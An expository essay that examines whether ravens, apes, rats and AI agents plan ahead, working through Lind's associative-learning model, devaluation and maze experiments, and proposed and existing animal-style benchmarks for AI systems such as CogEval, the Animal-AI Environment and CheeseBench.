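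The experimenters chose these tasks to avoid food hiding, but only partly succeeded, because the ravens kept their stones and bottle caps safe by hiding them, much as they would have hidden food.

### What the training had already taught

Each bird had already exchanged a bottle cap for food 35 times before the first test. The first trials therefore rule out a habit learned during the test, but not a preference learned before it. Correct choices also brought food throughout the study, which would have kept such a preference strong.

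This is the main objection of the psychologists Jonathan Redshaw, Alex Taylor and Thomas Suddendorf, who proposed in 2017 that the ravens had learned by association. In Scientific American's report on the ravens, Taylor and Redshaw suggest adding a second tool, or destroying the reward box while the bird watches. If the bird still took the stone after seeing the box destroyed, it would be responding to the stone rather than to any expected use. A revaluation test relies on the same logic. Hampton (2019), in *Parallel overinterpretation of behavior of apes and corvids*, also denies that the study demonstrates planning and asks for experiments that explicitly test the alternative explanations.

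The effect of delay is open to a similar objection. The test without a delay came last, when the birds had had the most practice. They also walked past the box or the bartering person on their way to the tray, so they had a fresh reminder of what the object was for, and every correct choice brought food almost at once. Any of these differences could have made the stone more attractive, whether or not the birds were thinking about how long they would have to wait.

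Suddendorf and Michael Corballis had set out stricter criteria for the spoon test in 2010:

- The experimenter should use single trials, so that the action has to draw on memory of a particular event.
- The problem should be new, to exclude inborn responses and relevant earlier learning.
- The subject should prepare at a different time and place from where the preparation pays off.
- The problems should come from more than one domain, such as tool use and bartering.

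The second criterion implies that the object should have little or no history of reward. Kabadayi argues that the raven study met all four criteria, because he and Osvath analysed first trials separately and used tasks unlike anything ravens do in nature. But although the bartering problem was new to the species, each bird had already solved it dozens of times by the time of the test.

Osvath and Kabadayi (2018) replied to the critics in *Contrary to the Gospel, Ravens Do Plan Flexibly*. As Lind quotes them, they define flexible planning as deciding about futures one cannot currently perceive, in domains for which one has no predisposition. This definition rules out instinct and responses to a visible goal but still allows learning from reward, and Lind built a simulation to show how much such learning can do.

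### Two stored values

Lind's model relies on conditioned reinforcement, in which a neutral object becomes rewarding because it has regularly preceded a reward. Animal trainers use it when they sound a clicker before giving food. After enough repetitions, a rabbit will learn a new action even when the click is the only reward. Similarly, a stone that regularly leads to a food box could become rewarding in itself.

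The model keeps two kinds of stored value. One, v, is the value of doing a particular thing when faced with a particular stimulus, such as taking a stone when a stone is there. The other, w, is the value of the stimulus itself. When an action leads from one stimulus to the next, both values change:

change in v = α × (u′ + w′ − v)

change in w = α × (u′ + w′ − w)

Here u′ is the inborn value of the next stimulus, which is high for food and zero for a box, and w′ is the value that the next stimulus has acquired through learning. α is the speed of learning, as in the model of food-caching birds. Each value moves towards a target that includes w′, so value can pass backwards from the food to the box and from the box to the stone.

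Lind set α to 0.2 and the value of the large reward to 6. Suppose all learned values start at zero, and a raven takes a stone, arrives at the box, uses the stone and gets food. To keep the arithmetic simple, we can ignore the small penalty Lind attached to each action.

On the first trial, the bird encounters the stone and then the box. The box's value is still 0, so the stone's value doesn't change. Then the food arrives, and the box's value rises by 0.2 × 6, to 1.2. On the second trial, the stone leads to a box worth 1.2, so the stone's value rises by 0.2 × 1.2, to 0.24. The box's value then rises by 0.2 × (6 − 1.2), to 2.16. On the third trial, the stone's value rises by 0.2 × (2.16 − 0.24), to 0.62, and the box's value rises to 2.93. The same calculation gives the later rows of the table.

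| Training trials | Value of the box | Value of the stone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.16 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 2.93 | 0.62 |
| 6 | 4.43 | 2.07 |
| 8 | 4.99 | 2.98 |
| 35 | 6.00 | 5.98 |

Starting from zero, the value of *taking* the stone (v) grows exactly as the value of the stone itself (w) does, because the two have the same target. The choice between actions depends on v:

probability of an action = exp(β × v for that action) / sum of exp(β × v) over all available actions

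The simulated animal chooses at random when β is zero and nearly always takes the action with the highest value when β is large. Lind used β = 1.

The small treat had a value of 2 in the simulations. After three training trials, the stone was worth less than that, and in a straight choice between the two, the simulated bird would usually take the treat. By the sixth trial, the stone was worth slightly more. The bird would take the stone 52% of the time after six trials, 73% after eight and 98% after 35.

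In Lind's model, the bird usually takes the stone because the stone has become worth more to it than the treat. The bird would look as if it were controlling itself, but it has no impulse to control. Alice Auersperg, who was not involved in the raven study, interpreted the treat test differently. She told Gizmodo that it showed birds controlling an impulse to feed, and that they were not just taking the object because they associated it with food. However, fish and shore crabs also learn to reject small prey when larger prey is plentiful, and few people would attribute that behavior to willpower.

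Kabadayi argues that if the tool were valuable only in itself, and more valuable than the treat, a bird should take the tool every time. That is true of an animal that always picks the best option it knows, but under Lind's choice rule an animal picks the better option most of the time and sometimes picks the worse one.

A raven can also succeed after the long delay without planning. It remembers overnight that bottle caps are good to have, so it can prefer one without thinking about the next day's exchange. When the person comes back in the morning, the bird can do what it has always done with a bottle cap. The simulated raven chooses from the tray based on how well similar choices turned out before, and nothing in the model represents the person's return. It still satisfies Osvath and Kabadayi's definition of planning, which is a good reason to want a stricter definition.

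### What the simulations matched and missed

Lind ran 500 simulated animals through each study, with the same learning settings throughout. Like the real animals, they chose the useful object more often than chance. The simulated ravens did better than the simulated apes, as in the real experiments, because they had more training and had already learned that the other objects were useless. Both real and simulated apes improved over the two tube experiments and did worse when they switched to the hook. The model also reproduced the ravens' lower scores when a treat was on the tray and their near-perfect scores when there was no delay. Lind attributes the near-perfect scores to how often a correct choice earned food. With a delay, the bird had to choose the object twice for each reward, first at the tray, where it got nothing, and again after the wait.

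Lind also ran the simulations without w to see whether it was necessary. Without it, taking a stone never gains value, because the bird next meets a box, which has no inborn value. Taking the treat does gain value, so these simulated birds took it more and more often, while the real ravens did the opposite. The simplest kind of learning from reward therefore can't explain the ravens' behavior, and critics who doubt that animals plan need the richer kind that includes w.

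The full model also failed to match some results. The real ravens did better with the stone than the simulation predicted, perhaps because they had grown up handling many kinds of objects. With the bottle cap, the simulated chance of taking the treat was close to zero, but the real birds took it in 15 of 56 trials. The fit was worst for the apes that were rewarded for carrying the hook without using it, because the simulated apes brought it more often than the real ones did. Lind points out that a higher cost for each action would reduce this gap, but one can always find some adjustment after seeing the result.

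Lind also had to assume values of 6 for the large reward and 2 for the treat, because nobody had measured how much more the ravens liked the large reward. A treat worth 5 would have been much harder to resist.

A more serious gap is that the simulated apes only had to choose the right object, while the real ones had to carry it to another room, keep it for an hour or a night, and carry it back. Lind assumed that the animals already had everyday skills such as holding objects and moving between rooms, and gave the model no separate action for keeping a tool. An ape that likes the tool might well keep it, and a longer version of the model could include this. But the ape study was interesting because the apes kept the tool, and the current model explains this less well than it explains their choice.

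Lind concludes that associative learning cannot be ruled out as a complete explanation of these studies, which seems right. The simulations show that success with a well-rewarded tool is weak evidence of planning, though they do not show that the animals learned by association.

### Behaviour that reward history explains less well

*Great apes can defer exchange* describes two studies with different results. Dufour and Sterck trained chimpanzees extensively to exchange an object for food, but the chimpanzees did not collect the object when there was an hour's delay before the exchange. In the follow-up study, two chimpanzees and two orangutans learned a similar exchange in an average of 8.5 trials, and both species managed it after a delay. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that animals save whatever has most often brought food, because more training should then make them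 more likely to save the object.

So the apes do not seem to collect rewarded objects blindly. But the two groups differed in more than the amount of training. The apes in the second study regularly exchanged things with people in daily life. Chimpanzees also usually hand objects over only when a person asks, so a token may interest them only when a person is nearby. Results from long-tailed macaques suggest that enough training can produce tool saving, because the monkeys failed to save a tool for later unless experimenters had shaped the behaviour extensively.

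Experiments can also examine how an animal prepares beyond choosing an object. Roberts and Feeney had objected that an ape might take a tool because it understands what the tool does, without expecting to use it an hour later. In response, Bräuer and Call (2015), in *Apes Produce Tools for Future Use*, gave 25 apes wooden boards instead of ready-made tools. The apes could bite sticks off the boards and use them to push grapes out of tubes, but could use each stick only once. They had eight minutes to make sticks while a panel blocked the tubes, then one or two minutes to use them. In some trials all eight tubes held grapes, in some only one did, and in others the grapes lay on a table where the apes didn't need a stick.

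The apes made sticks in advance mainly when they needed them. A fixed liking for sticks cannot explain this, because it would have led them to make just as many in every condition. However, they made fewer than two sticks per trial on average, even when eight would have been useful. They could also see the apparatus while they worked. In training, they had earned food by breaking a board when there was a grape in a tube, so seeing a grape there again could have triggered the same response.

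In *An Orangutan Hangs Up a Tool for Future Use* (2018), Mulcahy himself later acknowledged a weakness in the tool-saving studies: the apes did nothing to protect their tools and often lost them. The paper reports on Riau, a zoo orangutan who raked in fruit with a long, heavy stick. During one session, without any training to do so, Riau began wedging the stick into the fence between rounds. Mulcahy then tested him over 12 days, six rounds a day with a minute's wait between them. Before the last wait, he showed Riau that the food container was empty.

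Riau hung up the stick in 59 of 60 waits when more fruit was coming, and in only 1 of 12 when there was none. The stick had been equally useful beforehand in both cases, so the difference depended on whether Riau could expect to use it again. When the stick was lighter, he held on to it instead. The evidence is still modest because it comes from one animal and one-minute waits, and the sight of the container could have become a cue through earlier rounds in which hanging up the stick had been rewarded. But this experiment is closer to the example of the girl taking her spoon to bed than most tool-saving experiments are, because Riau did something new with a familiar tool.

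### A file that was useful only once

Suppose developers train an AI agent on thousands of computing jobs, and saving a copy of a settings file early on often makes a later step succeed. The trained agent will save the file in its next job too. This is useful, but like the ravens' preference for bottle caps, it doesn't demonstrate foresight. A longer delay would not make the test stricter, because what the agent learned in training stays in its weights. A small immediate reward for leaving the file behind would not make it stricter either, if saving the file has earned more in the past.

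A better test reverses the histories, so that the item the agent will need has been useful only once and the distractors have been useful many times. The agent could work in a series of numbered workspaces and take one file with it whenever it moves. Three files, with made-up names, have each helped in 20 earlier jobs. A fourth, "brill", has helped only once, when it opened a locked archive. Brill was already in that workspace, so the agent has never been rewarded for carrying it. Later, in workspace 7, the agent finds another locked archive of the same kind, but brill is not there and the agent has to move on.

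The test takes place in workspace 3, which contains no mention of archives. All four files are available, and the schedule lists workspace 7 next. An agent that acts on what it expects to find there should take brill.

Lind's equations predict that an agent relying on stored values would rarely choose brill. After a single use, the archive has gained value but brill has not, just as the stone was worth nothing after the first training trial. If each of the other three files has led to a reward of 6 by the same two-step path 20 times, taking it has a value of about 5.6. With β = 1, the agent would then choose brill about once in 800 choices. Other learning rules can credit an earlier step after a single success, but they would still favour the other three files because of their longer record.

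The agent might also take brill because it is unusual, or because the archive is a recent event. A second group of agents should therefore have the same history but a schedule that leads to workspace 8, where they have seen a job that needs one of the older files. If agents take brill equally often whichever workspace comes next, they are responding to the file, not to where they are going. The files have made-up names because a language model might take one called "key" regardless of the schedule.

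The limit of one file per move is also essential, because an agent that can copy everything does not have to decide what it will need. Mulcahy and Call's apes could pick up several objects at once, which makes their choices somewhat harder to interpret than the ravens'.

The test should count only an agent's first choice, made before the agent finds out whether that choice was right. Running 200 copies of an agent could provide 200 first trials, whereas the ravens could provide only eight in total.

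Riau's stick suggests adding a test in which the software deletes any file within ten minutes unless the agent takes a moment to protect it. An agent that protects brill only when workspace 7 is ahead is doing something it did not learn from past rewards. The experimenter could also follow Bräuer and Call by making each copy of brill work only once and setting the number of locked archives to zero, one or eight. If the agent expects to need the copies, the number it makes should increase with the number of archives.

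An agent that leaves brill behind may have failed to look ahead, or may never have understood what the file does. The experimenter can find out which by giving some copies of the agent the same four files when the locked archive is already present. If these copies use brill at once and the others still leave workspace 3 without it, the agent knows how to open the archive but fails to prepare for it.

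## Changing the goal or the route after learning

A raven may choose a stone that has often earned food because it has stored a value for the stone or because it expects to use the stone later. Destroying the reward box in front of the bird, as Taylor and Redshaw suggested, would distinguish between these explanations, because the bird could learn that the stone had become useless without having to use it.

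A model-free subject chooses actions by their stored values, while a model-based subject works out their consequences. A stored value changes only when the subject repeats the action and experiences the new consequences. A model-based subject knows what leads to what separately from what each outcome is worth, so it can combine a new fact with what it already knew. The subject's first choice after a change, before it has experienced the new consequences, therefore helps show which method it is using.

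### A food that made rats ill

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them a second food for free. They then taught some rats to dislike the earned food and others to dislike the free food. They did this by following the food with an injection that made the rats ill, according to *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005). When the lever came back, pressing it no longer produced food, and the rats that disliked the earned food pressed less than those that disliked the free food.

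All the rats had been rewarded for pressing, so the stored value of the lever should have been the same in both groups. Lind's equations change the value of pressing only after a press, so they predict no difference between the groups. Illness and a general loss of appetite cannot explain the difference either, because both groups had been ill and each had come to dislike one of the foods. Later tests confirmed that the two dislikes were about equally strong.

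Testing in extinction, meaning without rewards, is essential. In a later experiment, reported in *Stimulus control of habits*, rats that disliked sucrose pellets pressed the lever as often as rats that did not, as long as no pellets came. Once presses produced pellets again, the rats that disliked them pressed less. If the researchers had run only the rewarded test, they might have concluded that the rats had foreseen an outcome they were actually learning about during the test.

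Using two levers helps to rule out tiredness or low motivation as the reason an animal presses less. In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, rats learned to press two levers, each for a different food, and then ate their fill of one of the foods. For the first five minutes of the test, neither lever delivered food. The rats pressed less on the lever for the food they no longer wanted, whereas tiredness or low motivation would have reduced pressing on both.

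A rat can also fail this test without acting out of habit. Balleine and colleagues describe experiments in which thirsty rats earned a sugar solution in a single session and were then ill once. They pressed less only if they had tasted the solution again before the test, apparently because the others had not yet discovered that they disliked it. Similarly, *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* reports that rats trained while hungry kept pressing when they were less hungry, unless they had already eaten the pellets in that state. Researchers should therefore check separately that the outcome has lost its value. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that weak devaluation makes people's goal-directed actions look like habits.

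A drop in an action after its reward loses value can also be mistaken for evidence that the animal is considering consequences. Balleine and colleagues trained rats to perform two actions in sequence for sucrose, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. Rats that became ill straight after the session later performed the second action less than rats that became ill six hours afterwards, but performed the first just as often. In another experiment, tasting the sucrose again reduced the first action and had no further effect on the second. The researchers suggest that actions close to the food depend partly on learned reactions to cues associated with it. If so, a drop in the last action before a reward is weaker evidence that the animal is considering consequences than a drop in an earlier one.

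*Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* notes that long training turned goal-directed actions into habits in some rat studies, but not all, and that this effect has been hard to find in people. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* also points to many studies in which actions stayed goal-directed after extensive training. So an experimenter cannot assume that a well-practised subject is relying on stored values.

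Even a clear success shows only a limited ability. Adams and Dickinson's rats used what they knew about the result of one action, and that result normally came soon after the action. They did not have to work out a route or prepare for the next day.

### Unrewarded mazes and blocked routes

Blodgett in 1929, and later Edward Tolman, studied whether rats learn about a maze without being rewarded. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) describes rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty and ignored the food and water they passed. When put back in the maze hungry or thirsty, they rushed to the right place. Tolman called this latent learning because the knowledge did not show until the animal had a use for it.

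Values stored from past reward cannot easily explain this, since the rats had not eaten or drunk in the maze. In the simplest version of the experiment, rats explore an empty maze and food is added later. The explorers might do better only because they are calmer or less distracted, which could be tested by letting a comparison group explore a different maze. Calmness would not explain why thirsty rats go to the water and hungry rats go to the food. But a rat could associate a place with water and approach it when thirsty, without working out a route.

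A detour test, which blocks the usual route, can show that an animal is not simply repeating a fixed series of turns. However, an animal that meets the barrier might turn back and choose another route by past reward alone. To rule this out, an experimenter could use three routes, with the short and middle ones sharing a final stretch. If a barrier on that stretch closes both, an animal relying on past reward would tend to try the middle route, while one using knowledge of the layout would tend to take the long one. The food should be out of sight and smell, and only the first choice after the animal meets the barrier should count.

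Tolman also tested whether rats could find shortcuts, as Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues recount in *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval* (2023). This test is useful because the animal has never been rewarded for taking the shortcut. However, an animal that can sense the direction of the goal may take the shortcut without knowing the layout.

### Two doors and two rooms

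A third way of choosing falls between stored values and planning. A subject can store predictions of which places usually follow each choice, and store separately how much each place is worth. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the successor representation and usually credit it to a 1993 paper by Peter Dayan. A small example, adapted from a CogEval prompt, shows how to distinguish it from the other two.

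A lobby has two doors. The left door leads to the left corridor and then to the red room, which contains $10. The right door leads to the right corridor and then to the blue room, which contains $50. After enough visits, a model-free subject has a stored value of 10 for the left door and 50 for the right. A subject with a successor representation has instead stored how many times it expects to visit each place after each choice:

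| First choice | Left corridor | Right corridor | Red room | Blue room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left door | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Right door | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

To value a door, it multiplies each number in the row by the money in that place and adds the results. The left door is worth (1 × 10) + (0 × 50) = 10, and the right door is worth 50. A model-based subject stores only single steps, such as "left door to left corridor" and "left corridor to red room". When it has to choose, it follows these steps one by one and gets the same two values. All three subjects choose the right door.

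Suppose the experimenter puts the subject directly into the red room, where it finds $100, and then into the blue room, where there is still $50. Back in the lobby, the model-free subject chooses the right door. It still values the left door at 10 and the right door at 50 because it has not been through either door since the change. The subject using the successor representation values the left door at 1 × 100 = 100, and the model-based subject also gets 100 by following the steps, so both choose the left door.

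For the route change, we go back to the original amounts. The experimenter puts the subject in the left corridor, which now leads to the blue room, and then in the right corridor, which now leads to the red room, without letting it pass through the lobby. The model-free values are still 10 and 50. The successor representation has new predictions for the corridors, but its rows for the doors still predict that the left door leads to the red room, so a subject using it values that door at 10 and goes right. The model-based subject traces the path from the left door to the left corridor and then to the blue room, values that door at 50, and goes left.

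| How the subject chooses | Value of left and right door after the reward change | Choice | Value of left and right door after the route change | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored values (model-free) | 10 and 50 | Right | 10 and 50 | Right |
| Stored predictions (successor representation) | 100 and 50 | Left | 10 and 50 | Right |
| Working out each step (model-based) | 100 and 50 | Left | 50 and 10 | Left |

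The reward change therefore separates stored values from the other two methods, and the route change separates stored predictions from planning. The corridors are necessary because, if each door opened straight into a room, the subject could discover the new route only by going through a door, and would then update its predictions for that door.

Another control is to raise the money in the red room from $10 to only $20. All three subjects should still go right. A subject that goes left is probably switching whenever anything changes.

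Many subjects may mix these methods. *Cognitive Effort in the Two-Step Task* (2025) uses a common formula in which the value of a choice is a weighted average of its model-based and model-free values. If w is the weight on the model-based value, the left door is worth 100w + 10(1 − w) = 10 + 90w after the reward change. That exceeds 50 only if w is above 0.44. A subject with w = 0.4 would fail this test but would pass if the red room contained $200.

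Learning between the change and the test can also make the results harder to interpret. DQN, the Atari program described earlier, trains on stored samples of past steps. Once it had learned that the left corridor was worth 50, replaying an old step from the left door to that corridor would raise the door's value too. It could then pass the route test using stored values alone. To find out how a system chooses using what it has already learned, the experimenter should switch off training before the test.

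### What AI systems have done

A system can have a model of its environment and still adjust poorly when rewards change. Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues (2025), in *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained agents to gather food from patches that gradually ran out. DreamerV2, which learns to predict its environment, learned to leave each patch at close to the best time. But Momennejad and colleagues cite earlier work in which DreamerV2 and two other model-based systems failed to adjust flexibly after a reward change. One likely reason is that DreamerV2 uses its predictions mainly to train a policy, which needs more training before it changes.

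CogEval was an early attempt to give such tests to language models. In 2023, Momennejad and colleagues described rooms, people or objects and the connections between them to eight models, including GPT-4, and asked which choice would earn the most. They then described a change in the rewards or the connections and asked again. On a scale where 1 is perfect, GPT-4 scored 0.67 on reward changes, 0.60 on route changes and 0.55 on the simpler of two kinds of detour. It sometimes invented connections or went in loops, although models could often list the real connections when asked.

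These scores are weak evidence of how GPT-4 chose. It got only 0.58 when asked for the path with the largest reward before anything had changed, so many of its later errors may have come from not understanding the layout. In the published two-door examples, both changes reverse the right answer, so a model that switched its answer after any change would pass. The models also read the layout in the prompt rather than learning it through experience, as Momennejad and colleagues acknowledge. These models are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

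Lampinen and colleagues ran an experiment closer to Tolman's work with rats. They trained agents to find objects in a set of fixed mazes. Each maze contained 20 objects, of which 15 served as goals in training. The agents often passed the other five but did not have to go to them until the test. Agents that relied on their weights alone reached the trained goals from new starting points, but did much worse on the five new goals. Some of their successes probably came from wandering until they found the object.

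At least in the version where the agents learned from rewards, their training also required them to reconstruct what they saw, so they had not simply ignored the other objects. The agents did significantly better on the new goals when the researchers put records of relevant past episodes in their context, but still much worse than on the trained goals. Because the researchers chose the records, the result shows that old episodes can help with a new goal, but not that the agents could have found the right ones themselves.

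In a simpler experiment from the same study, models learned facts in one direction, such as "Plato taught Aristotle", and then had to answer the reverse question. They almost always failed when relying on their weights alone, but succeeded when the original statement was in context. This suggests that language models may use what is in their context much more flexibly than what they learned in training. However, the models in these experiments were small and trained from scratch, and Lampinen and colleagues point to other studies in which language models did make some inferences of this kind.

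In *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology*, Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim. They trained language models on the models' own answers without checking whether the answers were right, then trained them with rewards. On mathematics problems, the unrewarded stage raised one Llama model's average score from 9.4% to 22.3%. The rewarded stage raised it to 41.3%, compared with 40.6% for a copy trained with rewards throughout.

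The comparison with rats is weak. Tolman's rats learned where things were and later used this for a new goal, whereas these models practised the same kind of problem in both stages. The paper's mathematical explanation also assumes that the answers a model already favours tend to be better, so that training strengthens existing tendencies. The final advantage was small, between 0.4 and 3.1 percentage points across all six models tested on mathematics. Most of the 3.1-point gain came from five more correct answers on two short tests.

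What a system is trained on may affect whether it can adjust later. Baumgartner, Burgess and Spens (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, trained small GPT-2 models on routes through grids. Models trained on random walks developed something like a map, while models trained on shortest paths kept relying on the sequence of directions they had been given. An agent trained only on efficient routes may therefore have less information about the alternatives when a route closes.

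Newer models seem well suited to route changes when the facts are in context. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, gave 11 models statements such as "Alice has daughter Beth" and "Beth has daughter Carol". They altered the models' internal activity and found that the models mostly stored the single links and combined them when asked, as a planner would. In some cases, especially with family trees, the models seemed to have worked out part of the answer in advance. The test used two-link questions about relationships, so it does not show what an agent does over a long series of actions.

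Old associations can still influence an otherwise competent agent. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that an agent solved every maze in which it had to fetch a key to open a door. But when a maze had two equally short routes and a key that opened nothing, the key still affected the agent's behaviour. The researchers suspect that the agent had learned from its training text that keys are useful in games. If so, the agent resembles a rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants.

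### When the change arrives as text

Experimenters usually tell a language model in words that something has changed. If a prompt says that the left door now leads to the better room, a model that chooses that door may show only that it can follow a statement. Instructions may also affect tests of people. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, de Wit and colleagues report five failed attempts to create habits in people through long training. They suggest that they may have failed partly because they told participants which outcomes had lost their value. Such an instruction may prompt people to think about their goals and override a habit they would otherwise show.

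An agent that is told about a goal may not adopt it fully, either. In *Technical Report* (2025), experimenters switched goals while agents were managing simulated investments, then asked the agents what their goal was. Agents whose stated goal had drifted from the one in their main instructions nearly always described a mixture of the instructed goal and the competing one.

In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) propose a devaluation test for agents, which they have not run. One copy of an agent would get brief training with rewards, and an identical copy would get long training. The experimenter would then make one outcome worthless, either by telling the copies or by setting that outcome's reward to zero without comment in a separate phase, and test both copies without feedback. They also suggest a "told copy", which reads a description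 of the training history but gets no training. If the told copy behaves like the trained ones, the training may have added nothing beyond what a description could produce. This control is useful because a model that has read about habits might imitate them.

The silent version is more useful for testing planning. The agent should discover the change during one job and need that knowledge in another, with no indication that the two jobs are connected. For example, an agent might collect records using two request forms with made-up names, "plim" and "torvo". Plim goes through relay 4 to the north archive and returns 10 useful records. Torvo goes through relay 9 to the south archive and returns 50. The agent uses each form several times and sees every step.

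Later, the agent gets a separate job checking the labels on the relays, where it can see that relay 4 now leads to the south archive and relay 9 to the north. Nothing in this job mentions the forms. The agent then returns to collecting records and may send one request. If it works out the new route, it should choose plim. To test a reward change instead, the second job could be to count the records in each archive, and the north archive could hold 100 useful records. In a control, the north archive could hold 20, so that torvo would still be the better choice.

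The agent still reads about the change, since it reads everything, but it never reads which form is better. It has to connect what it saw in one job with what it learned in the other. Experimenters could tell another group of agents, just before they choose, that plim now reaches the south archive. If these agents choose plim but those that had to discover the change do not, the difficulty is in making the connection.

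The better form should vary between copies of the agent, in case the model simply likes one of the names.

An agent with fixed weights can still act as if it had stored values, by copying the most successful action in its transcript or notes. To test for a habit in the weights, the experimenter would first have to train the agent on the forms, as Schulz and Scheuber propose.

The changes an agent can handle can also depend on what its notes record. "Torvo is best" is a stored value, which becomes misleading after either change. "Plim ends at the north archive" is a stored prediction, so the agent can adjust when that archive gains records but not when the relays change. To work out the new route, the agent needs notes of the separate steps, such as "plim uses relay 4". If an agent with only the shorter notes fails, the experimenter can give the separate steps to another copy when it has to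 choose, to see whether the first agent lacked only that information.

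## Animal-style tests already given to AI systems

Researchers have already given AI systems many tests taken from animal laboratories, though the request forms and relays are only a proposal. The Temporal Generalization Test of Bhandari and colleagues adapts one experiment with jays, and CogEval adapts Tolman's mazes. Other projects rebuild whole families of tasks. These adaptations can easily lose controls that animal researchers took years to work out, for instance when a programmer adds a map that shows what the rat had to remember.

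### A laboratory inside a video game

The Animal-AI Environment is a video game built to serve as an animal laboratory. A program or a person steers a small round animal through a walled arena, seen from ground level (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023, *The Animal-AI Environment*). Green and yellow balls add points, as food rewards a rat, and red zones subtract them. The score usually also falls over time, so the player has a reason to hurry, as a hungry animal does. Researchers can use walls, ramps, tunnels, buttons and movable blocks to rebuild mazes, lever boxes and tests of tool use.

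To test memory, an experimenter can black out the view for a while, or hold the animal still at the start so it has to watch before it can act. In one task, the animal sees food in the middle of a red zone, then the lights go out while the food rolls behind a wall.

The game also has food that decays or ripens, so it has the main elements of the waxworm experiment. But decaying food fades from yellow to grey and carries a ring that empties, so any player who can see it can tell what it is worth. To test memory for how long ago something happened, an experimenter would have to keep the food out of sight until the player had chosen.

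The game has 900 test tasks in ten levels. Level 7 repeats easier tasks with periods of darkness, and level 8 hides food behind other objects, so these two levels most directly test how agents handle things they can no longer see. The organisers of a 2019 competition with more than 60 entrants kept the tasks secret until the agents had finished training. The two best agents, which had learned by trial and error over 70 million and 20 million steps, beat children aged 6 to 10 at fetching food in the open and roughly matched them on simple choices, but the children did better overall. Level 8 was hard for both the agents and the children. Because the comparison group was human, the results do not show how a jay or a chimpanzee would do.

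We can learn more from a simple program that Voudouris and colleagues wrote by hand than from the winners. It heads for any food it can see and frees itself when it gets stuck, and nothing in its description involves remembering where food was. Yet on level 7, which includes periods of darkness, it did about as well as agents that were much better overall. An agent can therefore do well on that level without remembering what it saw before the lights went out, just as Dekleva's chimpanzees earned food without remembering where it was hidden.

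Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024), in *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, connected three language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to the game and gave them 40 of the tasks. The models passed some of the easiest ones, but the children did better on every level. These models are now several generations old, but even with current models the study would be a weak test of memory, because all the earlier pictures from a task stayed in the context window. A model could look back at pictures of the food after it had vanished. The controls were also clumsy. A model got only one picture after each command, so it could turn past a ball without seeing it. Models also often lined up with a ball and just missed it, so a failure on level 8 may have been caused by poor steering.

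More recent research on hidden objects has turned to AI models that generate video. *MemoBench* (2026) tests whether an object is still there when the camera looks away and then returns. One model, FantasyWorld, produced better-looking pictures than another, LingBot-World, but was much worse at bringing the object back, so visual quality is a poor guide to memory. In *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared 14 video models on a 300-question exam about hidden and solid objects. They also trained a model on similar examples, and it ranked first in its category, though this may reflect practice with similar scenes. A video model only has to show the object again, whereas an animal has to use what it remembers to choose where to go.

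### Rodent mazes drawn in text

*CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) turns nine rodent experiments into small maps made of text characters. Several are mazes with one place to find, such as the Morris water maze, in which a rat swims until it finds a platform. In the radial arm maze, the subject must collect food from four of eight arms without going back to an arm it has emptied. Another task shows a sample and, after a short delay, rewards choosing the option that does not match it. The rest test whether the subject learns to press a lever, avoid a punishment after a warning signal, and prefer a place where it received rewards.

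The model can step forward, turn left or right, or stay put. Every task uses the same prompt, which doesn't include the goal. The model has to learn the goal from the rewards, as laboratory animals do, which most AI tests don't require. It sees its last five exchanges with the maze and can carry forward a note of up to 500 characters.

Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded 86.7% of the time on average, compared with an estimated 78.9% for rodents and 38.0% for random moves. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 82.2%, and the best model with publicly available weights scored 68.0%. The difference was largest in the radial arm maze, where Opus 4.7 succeeded in every trial and no open-weight model exceeded 10%. On the avoidance task, most of the stronger models scored 10–40%, while one open-weight model reached 95%.

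The comparison with rodents is loose because no rodent ran these mazes. Bugaud chose a pass mark for each task and used published learning curves, which record measures such as swimming distance or number of errors, to estimate how often a trained animal would reach it. The 70% figure for avoidance comes from rats that had exercised on a treadmill, while sedentary rats reached about 53%. Bugaud describes the estimates as order-of-magnitude reference points, so a lead of eight percentage points means little.

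The models' averages are also somewhat inflated, because each model played every task with three different views of the map and the average counts only its best view for each task. The stronger models mostly had ten trials per view. If a model's true success rate were 70% in all three views, its best score would average about 82% by luck alone. Bugaud reports that using only the standard view lowers scores by roughly 5 to 15 points, which could put even Opus 4.7 below the rodent estimate.

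A more serious problem is that some of the tasks no longer require memory. A rat in a water maze has to remember where the hidden platform is. In CheeseBench, the map shows the platform as a symbol, and a simple program that reads the map and walks to the symbol succeeds every time. The task still tests learning from reward, because a model has to discover that the symbol is worth reaching, but it does not test memory for a place.

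Success in the radial arm maze also doesn't clearly demonstrate memory. Bugaud describes the task as keeping track of visits over more than 20 steps, but the model's context window includes its last five exchanges, each with up to eight moves, so it may still contain as many as 40 moves. To test memory, an experimenter would have to remove everything from that history except the note, and check that the map does not show which arms still hold food.

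Failures are also hard to interpret. One open-weight model's average score ranged from 20% to 57% depending on the set-up. It scored 57% when given only its last exchange and 27% when given the last ten, so the longer record seems to have made it perform worse, although each condition had only 15 trials per task. Bugaud concludes that the scores measure a model together with its interface, which seems right.

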